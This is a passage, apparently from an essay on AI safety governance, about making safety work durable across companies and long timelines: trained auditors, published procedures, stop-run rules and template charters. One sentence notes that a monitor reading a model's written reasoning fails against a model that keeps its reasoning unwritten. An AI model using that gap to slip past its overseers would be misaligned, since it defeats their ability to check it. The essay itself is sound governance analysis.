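| A tested emergency procedure | Useful if others know of it | May lapse at the old company | Useful elsewhere |
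| A trained auditor | Can change employer | Takes the skill along | Can leave or object |
| A published model document | Available to the new leader | Still available | Still available |

Departures that weaken one company's safety work can help another's. Anthropic's founders took what they had learned at OpenAI with them, and Paul Christiano brought experience from Anthropic's trust to OpenAI. Trained people can also train others. If a course trains 20 auditors and 7% leave the profession each year, about ten will remain after a decade. But if each working auditor also trains one newcomer every ten years on average, the group will grow to about 27.

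Ord lists training students and founding research fields among the projects that can be worth a long wait. When he first met Allan Dafoe about ten years ago, he didn't know what Dafoe meant by "AI governance", but the field now has hundreds of practitioners. Ord guesses that if someone's best option would take five to ten years to produce results, it would still be the best about half the time after they took AI timelines into account.

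Procedures that depend on today's technology are less likely to stay useful. For example, a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning is useless for a model that doesn't write its reasoning down. A rule about who may stop a training run, whom they must tell and what evidence is needed to restart it should suit almost any system a company trains. People who expect long timelines should put more effort into rules like this, and record the reason for each step so that people who didn't write the rules can adapt them.

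Template governance documents could be especially useful to companies that don't exist yet. In 2013, the start-up investor Y Combinator published a standard investment contract, which start-ups adopted widely because it was free and saved them legal fees. Specialists could publish similar templates for an oversight trust's charter, an internal deployment policy or an audit plan. A developer founded in 2031 could adopt these in its first week, while it had few investors who might object. DeepMind's leaders, by contrast, were still asking for independence years after they had sold the company, when they had little bargaining power.

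But other companies can't copy a procedure that only one company's staff have seen. OpenAI wrote its guidelines for safety cases for its own training runs, yet any developer can use them because OpenAI published them. A funder who pays for work inside a company could ask it to agree, before the work begins, to publish the resulting procedures, perhaps with trade secrets removed.
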